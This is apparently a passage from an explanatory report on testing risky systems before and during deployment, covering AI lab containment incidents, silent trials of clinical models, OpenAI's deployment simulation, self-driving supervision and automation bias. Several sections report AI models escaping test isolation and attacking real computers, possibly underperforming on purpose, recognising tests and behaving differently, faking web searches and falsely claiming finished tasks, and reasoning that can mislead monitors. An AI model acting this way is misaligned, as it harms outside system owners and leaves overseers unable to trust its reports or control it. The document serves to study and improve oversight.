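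The European Commission takes a broader view of the law and evidently thinks that at least some duties apply during testing. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Soares also reported that, according to the Commission, OpenAI had failed to file a report that the Act required about an earlier escape, in May.

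The EU has not yet opened a formal case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that it was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, and possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A case on those grounds would depend on what precautions the companies took,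 and it would still have to overcome the research exemptions.

### Unreleased models at work inside the company

The test runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, but staff may use an unreleased model for months. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its customers' use of a misaligned model was less likely to lead to catastrophe than its own internal use. The report covers the company's models as of 15 July, when only staff could use the most capable one. One danger it considers is a model that deliberately does slightly poor work across many research tasks. Delaying release does not protect against this, because the people relying on the work are the developer's own researchers.

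METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

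The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. For anyone planning a research stage, the reviewers' reasoning matters more than their verdict, because if the risk is low only because the models aren't capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion no longer applies when a more capable model arrives, and the developer's staff will have that model first.

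METR had much fuller access for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic had passed a safety threshold through internal use, regardless of what it decided about release.

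Other companies use unreleased models in the same way, and outsiders have only begun to examine the practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from their internal agents, and METR published the assessment as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Outside permission in driving and medicine

Robotaxi companies and medical device makers need outside permission before their research can endanger the public. Robotaxi companies in California need a permit from the DMV, and US device studies need approval from an ethics board and sometimes the FDA. The sponsor of a US device study must also report unexpected serious harm to the FDA and the ethics boards within ten working days.

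Both systems apply once research reaches the public. A company can do as it likes with a car on a closed track. Most of the AI tests were also supposed to be closed off from the public, so a similar rule might not have applied to them until it was too late. It would have applied to the UK Institute's test, which put models with reduced safeguards on the live internet. An ethics board would probably also have asked about the people the models could reach online, who had not agreed to take part.

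### What to check before a test begins

The developer should test the isolation by trying to get out of the environment, and should test it again whenever the environment changes. Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that the connection was closed, and Anthropic repeated the mistake in its instructions to the models. OpenAI had tested its environment, but its models found weaknesses that nobody knew about. OpenAI now wants enough separate barriers that one failure doesn't open a path to the internet. Environments that contractors build need the same checks, since the faulty ones at Irregular affected both Anthropic and OpenAI.

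Somebody with the authority to stop a test must watch it while it runs. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every test where a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Because a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, a developer should also watch network traffic, which is how the UK Institute caught its incident. Alerts also have to reach the right people. One OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant it was, and the tests resumed.

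The instructions should state which systems the model may attack, which it must leave alone, and how it may use any internet connection. Anthropic thinks a clear scope might well have prevented its incidents. It also helps to tell the model it may stop and report that a task is impossible, and to check that the reward or score doesn't favour cheating over stopping. But a stated scope can't replace isolation, because a model may ignore it.

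The developer and any outside tester should agree in advance whom they will notify and how quickly. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The UK Institute stopped its tests on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. Hugging Face went to the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The agreement should cover the developer, the owners of any system the model may have entered, and any regulator entitled to know. The owners should be told within hours, because an intruder's software may still be running on their machines.

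## Running the system silently before anyone acts on it

A system can't do much damage during a test if its output doesn't affect any decisions. In a silent trial, testers feed the system real cases as they arrive, record its output, hide that output from the people making the decisions, and later compare it with what happened. Patients still get their ordinary care, and drivers still steer their own cars. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for this. Vehicle engineers usually call it shadow mode.

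Running the system on live cases shows whether it gets the data it needs in time, which tidy stored records can't show. Hiding the output also keeps the system's warnings from affecting the outcomes they are checked against. If a doctor sees a warning and treats the patient, and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the warning was false or the treatment worked.

### Silent trials in hospitals

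*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The team had built a model to predict, from ultrasound images, which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. They judged it mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

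A model for detecting obstructed kidneys had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from its original data. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on new patients without showing the clinical team its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that weren't.

The model performed worse mainly because the file format had changed. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than the original group and more often had the obstruction on the right, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the obstruction barely helped. The team retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC reached 0.91.

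Testing on the original images could not have revealed this fault, because they were all in the same format. Clinicians would soon have noticed a model flagging every kidney, but they might have missed a milder fault for months. A silent trial could catch that too.

The second trial also shows why one summary figure isn't enough. At the team's chosen threshold, the model caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of unobstructed ones. Because obstruction was uncommon, that works out to about four false flags for every correct one.

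Language-model systems can go through the same kind of trial. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system was scored with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of real events it finds. On stored notes, it scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. Over three months of silent running on 884 new notes, the nearest equivalent score was 0.72. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because the later figure also covered how severe each event was and what had caused it. Gallifant and colleagues attributed the drop to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

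Such drops seem to be common, though the evidence is limited. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies that met their criteria for evaluating medical AI after development. Good results on stored data often failed to carry over to new settings. They also cite a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance.

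A developer's statement that it ran a silent trial doesn't mean much by itself. A hospital should ask how many cases the trial covered, whether clinicians could see the output, and who decided what counted as a correct prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) adds useful things to check, including missing data, delays, results for different groups of patients, and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for.

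### What a silent trial would have caught at Epic's customers

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63, far below the performance Epic had claimed. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays (*From Algorithm to Bedside*, 2026). These figures imply that only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

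A hospital could have found this out with far fewer patients before switching on the alerts. In a silent trial of 1,000 stays, about 70 patients would have had sepsis, and the model would have missed about 47 of them. Even allowing for chance, the hospital could have been confident that the model missed more than half of the cases. The rule of three requires huge samples only when failures are rare, and this one was happening every week.

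The hospital would have had to decide what counts as sepsis, though, and a silent trial needs a definition that the hospital's own doctors would act on. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, imprecise and not what matters to patients or hospitals.

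Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

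| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Score at which it caught 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The third column is a good reason to test locally. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Michigan's results also exclude 30% of its sepsis cases, because the model can't reliably score patients who met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

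Results also depend on what the tester counts. The model produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 when each hospital stay counts once. When each prediction counts separately, the AUC is 0.62, and there are about 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse who has to answer the alerts would probably care more about the per-prediction results.

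The four health systems switched their alerts to version 2 without first running it silently, and kept version 1 running in the background for comparison. Wong and colleagues say that running both silently would have been ideal but wasn't feasible, because the hospitals depended on these models for patient care. Using version 2 for live alerts may have made it look more accurate than it was. The study defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so if an alert prompted a doctor to place those orders, the patient was more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which suggests that the effect was small.

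In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, according to Epic. Another 95, with 731 hospitals between them, had the new version.

### Shadow mode and replay in vehicles

In shadow mode, a person drives while the automated software runs in the background. The software receives the same camera and sensor readings as it would if it were driving and calculates how it would steer and brake, but it isn't connected to the controls. Engineers then look for moments when the software's plan differed from the driver's actions, such as when the driver braked hard and the software would have carried on, and try to find out why.

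When the software and the driver disagree, the driver may be the one who is wrong, so someone has to review the case or find an event that settles it, such as a near miss. Agreement doesn't prove the software is safe, because both may have overlooked the same cyclist.

In replay, engineers feed sensor readings recorded on earlier drives to a new version of the software and see what it would have done. Each update weakens the evidence from past miles, but testing every new version on the same recordings partly makes up for this. Replay works well for checking perception, such as whether the new version recognises an overturned lorry that the old one missed.

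Replaying a recorded drive works less well for checking driving decisions, because the recording can't change. If the new software would have slowed down two seconds earlier, the images still show the road from the original car's position. Engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the car move freely, as Waymo did with the fatal crashes from Chandler, but they then have to assume how everyone else on the road would have responded.

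### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step form of replay that OpenAI has developed for chatbots.

1. Testers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, which the user never sees.
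3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model, working from fixed instructions, counts how often each listed kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast for the new model.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, testers apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Most safety tests use prompts written or selected because they were likely to cause trouble. These tests can show that a model is capable of bad behaviour, but not how often it will behave badly for ordinary users. Researchers can estimate that rate directly by randomly sampling real use.

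Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as harassment, inventing facts and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample included only users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

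When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%). OpenAI's hard test prompts, which had led earlier models to misbehave, predicted it in seven (54%). The sample is small, and three of the hard prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism, where no model failed any prompt and the test therefore couldn't predict a change. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

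Predicting actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming each misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but in only three of the nine where it didn't. The simulation has its own errors, so when little has changed, the previous model's rate is hard to improve on. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, and the simulation gives some warning.

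The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate was 11, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment. The users and topics then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the artificial set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the likely main cause, a difference between the simulation software and the software behind ChatGPT.

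The evidence also isn't quite a test of forecasting before release. OpenAI filed its first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. The team didn't look at the real outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the new predictions to the results. But the original forecasts beat the hard prompts by a margin that could easily have been due to chance.

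The method's one success in finding a new kind of misbehaviour was in hindsight. The audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release. This is a single, fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of whether the audit would catch a rare one.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other programs. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, as the hacking incidents of 2026 showed. OpenAI instead had another model invent the response to each action, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses,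 and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. Anyone copying this approach should check that a model trying to get around the read-only restriction can't do so.

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, but they can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data.

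### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness matters before a release because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can pass the test and then behave worse in real use.

Conversations taken from real use contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues compared real traffic, simulated traffic and conventional tests, using GPT-5.2 and three measures.

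| Measure | Real traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the conversation, judges it to be a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how others will check or grade its work | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

All three rates in simulated traffic were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The conventional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests seemed to involve schoolwork or users trying out what it could do.

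The first measure covers what a model can work out when asked, and the other two cover what it considers unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, draw the same distinction in their tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. A model that can spot a test might never think about whether it is in one, in which case the ability may not affect its behaviour.

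Some newer models very often consider whether they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's because the tests and models differ. It also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of its suspicion. But testers have few cases in which the model didn't raise the possibility, so they have little to compare the others against.

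A model's written reasoning may also understate how often it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reported in June that its earlier model Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. This suspicion can make a model behave better, but it can also make it more dangerous. In the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 treated real computers as part of a simulation and kept attacking them.

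Simulating deployment therefore looks like one of the better ways to address evaluation awareness, at least for chat. But OpenAI's comparison used GPT-5.2, and a model more likely to treat its inputs as tests could detect smaller differences between simulated and real traffic, so developers would need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

### What can't appear when nobody reacts

Nobody sees a silent system's output, so nobody changes what they do in response. A silent trial therefore can't show what would happen if they did, however long it runs.

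When software drives a car, its small errors can build on one another. If it drifts slightly towards the kerb, it has to correct itself from there a moment later. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the software never has to recover from its own mistakes, and other drivers never respond to its hesitations.

OpenAI's simulation stops after one reply from the new model, and any earlier replies in the conversation came from the previous model. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, so this limit may matter little for most of the tracked categories. Emotional reliance, in which the model encourages a user to depend on it in a harmful way, might be an exception. The forecast was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1. The missing turns might explain the gap, since dependence builds up over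 a conversation, but the researchers didn't test this. The simulation also can't include uses that people invent only once the new model is available, or attacks that they design for it.

A silent trial in a hospital can count the alerts a model would raise, but it cannot show how many of them nurses would ignore by the end of a shift, or whether doctors would rely on the model too much. Finding out requires a study in which people see the output. After their silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 17 research staff reviewed some notes with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and the staff agreed with one another much more often, though part of that agreement may have come from following the same suggestions. They were also more likely to get every detail of a note right, but their grading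 of severity did not clearly improve.

Acting on the output also changes the outcomes that testers use to judge it, since an alert that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which this effect made successful models appear to get worse after deployment. A hospital that mistook this apparent decline for a real one might retrain or withdraw a model that was working.

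## Keeping a human supervisor over the system

To learn what a silent trial can't show, a developer has to let the system act. The developer usually starts by giving a person the power to overrule it. That person may be a safety driver in a test car, a doctor who considers the software's diagnosis before treating the patient, or a programmer who approves an AI agent's commands one at a time.

The supervisor has to stop errors from hurting anyone and also produce evidence about how well the system works. These jobs conflict, because when a safety driver brakes to prevent a crash, the developer can't learn whether the car would have crashed. A Tesla driver quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened." A driver who waits longer before stepping in gives the developer better evidence but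 has less time to prevent harm.

### Simulating what would have happened

Developers can use simulation to partly recover what would have happened if the human supervisor had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this.

1. Engineers give a simulator the car's position and motion just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor readings. The software version that was in the car then carries on driving.
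2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

The third step prevents false alarms. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. The car behind never needed to brake, so a simple replay shows it hitting the slower simulated car, though a real driver would probably have slowed down.

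Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators, and another 65,000 miles without them up to September 2020. They had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, and simulations added 29 that the operators had probably prevented. Five of the eight most serious events, those in which an airbag did or would have gone off, were simulated, so a record of real crashes alone would have left them out.

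The simulated outcomes are estimates. For simplicity, each model of another road user produced a single response to a given situation. Real drivers' reactions vary, and a slightly slower one can turn a near miss into a crash. Waymo also built the models itself and kept them private, so outsiders can't easily check them.

A driver can take over from the system and still have a close call. A company that logs only the moment of takeover can't distinguish a routine correction from a near-collision. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) recommends studying the seconds after the driver's first input, including how hard the driver had to brake and how close the car came to a collision.

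### Why takeovers per mile mislead

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often safety drivers took over, which engineers call a disengagement. Miles per disengagement is an unreliable way to rank the companies because, even with identical cars, a company will have more disengagements if it tests downtown rather than on quiet suburban streets, or if it tells its drivers to step in at the first doubt rather than wait.

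According to Waymo's simulations, more than 99.9% of its takeovers did not prevent any contact, so takeovers are only loosely connected to crashes. A company could halve its takeover count by changing its instructions to drivers, without making its cars any safer. If the new instructions made drivers hesitate, the cars would be more dangerous even though the published count had fallen.

It was unclear even what the count included. Schwall and colleagues took California's definition to cover only certain safety-relevant takeovers, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes it as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

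The California DMV dropped these reports in its 2026 rules because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report hard braking, immobilised vehicles, and takeovers that follow a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. These are better measures, but a company still has to decide what counts as a malfunction, and software can work as designed and still be dangerous. An Uber test car logged no sensor or system failures on the trip in which it killed a pedestrian.

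### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One Uber employee was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this timeline.

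| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
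| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 miles an hour |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its design also didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to watch for such people, and the operators said they routinely encountered them. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the software still had the fault.

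Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the speed of impact. Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the software did not alert her until the delay was over.

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

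The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. A second person could have noticed the hazard or reminded the operator to watch the road. Uber had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment contributed.

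Uber also expected operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, and not because the software had misidentified something. This rule let engineers see more of what the software would do, but gave operators less time to react. If an alert operator had braked that evening, the log would have shown an ordinary takeover. Unless engineers had simulated the next few seconds, they might not have learned that the car would otherwise have hit the woman at almost full speed.

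When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the delay. It also limited the cars to a one-mile loop at 25 miles an hour.

### Attention during long, uneventful monitoring

The operator's behaviour broke Uber's rules, but the NTSB also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when the system fails less often. Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants, though it tends to be weaker in simple tasks.

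Complacency can cancel out the benefit of better software. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its safety driver catches 99% of them. The car will crash about once every 100,000 miles. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer, but the driver now has little to do and catches only 90%, the crash rate stays the same.

Rules and training don't reliably keep operators attentive. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and banned phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it still found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It probably missed others, because it checked the video infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB thought regular checks would have caught violations and helped supervisors coach operators to stay attentive.

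### Tesla's removal of monitors in Austin

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. In December it tested cars with nobody inside, and on 22 January 2026 it began carrying passengers without a monitor, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported. At first only "a few" cars ran this way, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The Drive (2026) reported that staff were following the cars in other vehicles. Someone in a following car can help after a crash but can't take the wheel to prevent one.

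Starting with a few cars was sensible, but the public had little evidence that the cars were ready. Tesla's Austin robotaxis were in nine crashes in six months of 2025, with monitors on board, according to Transport Topics (2026). Outsiders couldn't tell how many were the software's fault because Tesla had asked the regulator to withhold the company's crash descriptions. Tesla released 17 descriptions in May 2026, and most of those crashes were not the software's fault, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

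Tesla also publishes a crash rate for customers' cars. Fortune (2026) reported it as one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on in the third quarter of 2025. Drivers were supposed to be supervising those cars, so the rate doesn't measure how the software would perform alone.

By 22 June 2026 the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors, according to *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Tesla didn't announce its 380,000 unsupervised miles until July, so it had fewer of them as evidence when it decided to remove the last monitors.

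On 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) put the planned deployment at about 1,000 cars, though Tesla started with only a few. If the software does badly in its other robotaxis, Tesla can put back a human monitor who can drive the car, but a monitor in a Cybercab would have no wheel or brake pedal to use.

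The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that Tesla itself certified the car as meeting federal standards, and that the agency will examine the data behind the certification. Stanciuc's *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (2026) notes that the agency is examining the vehicle, not its software. The inquiry may therefore settle whether the car can lawfully lack a brake pedal, but not whether the software drives well enough for the car to go without one.

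### Remote operators

Some driverless car companies have remote drivers, who steer and brake, as well as remote staff who send the car guidance. California's 2026 rules set training and qualification standards for both.

At least three Tesla robotaxis have crashed while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 in Austin, a safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another remote operator in Austin hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour, according to ArenaEV. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a safety monitor was in the car both times. In May 2026 in Houston, a car stopped in a dead-end road and ended up against a tree stump while an operator was trying to get it out. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in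 Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reported that this was the first crash Tesla formally recorded as remote operation.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from these reports, because they don't show how often remote operators drive without incident. But the problem deserves attention, because Tesla had fewer than 100 robotaxis in May and two of the 17 crashes it described that month involved remote driving. Remote operators usually take over when the software is already stuck, so they handle the difficult cases, and they may have a limited view and a delayed picture. The researcher Noah Goodall raised both concerns in WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*.

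Companies can limit the harm from remote driving by keeping speeds low. Tesla told regulators that it allows remote driving only below 10 miles an hour, according to SelfDrivingCars360's *Tesla robotaxis tied to two collisions*. Waymo's limit is 2 miles an hour, and in February it said it had used remote driving only in training.

### Doctors who review AI output

Doctors usually have more time than a safety driver, but they also miss errors when they trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI, each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate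 errors.

The doctors with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice, so if the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap in those cases would be about twice as large.

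Experience helps human supervisors catch an AI system's mistakes, but not reliably enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

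Neither experiment gives an error rate for real hospitals, because the cases were artificial and the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. But a more accurate system might make doctors check less, as happens with safety drivers.

Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT-5.1's advice, again with planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The light could still show green for wrong advice if all the models share the mistake.

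Medicine has one advantage over driving as a source of evidence, because researchers can sometimes still find out whether the system was right after a supervisor overrules it. If a radiologist overrules the software, for example, a later biopsy may show which was correct.

### Users who approve an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

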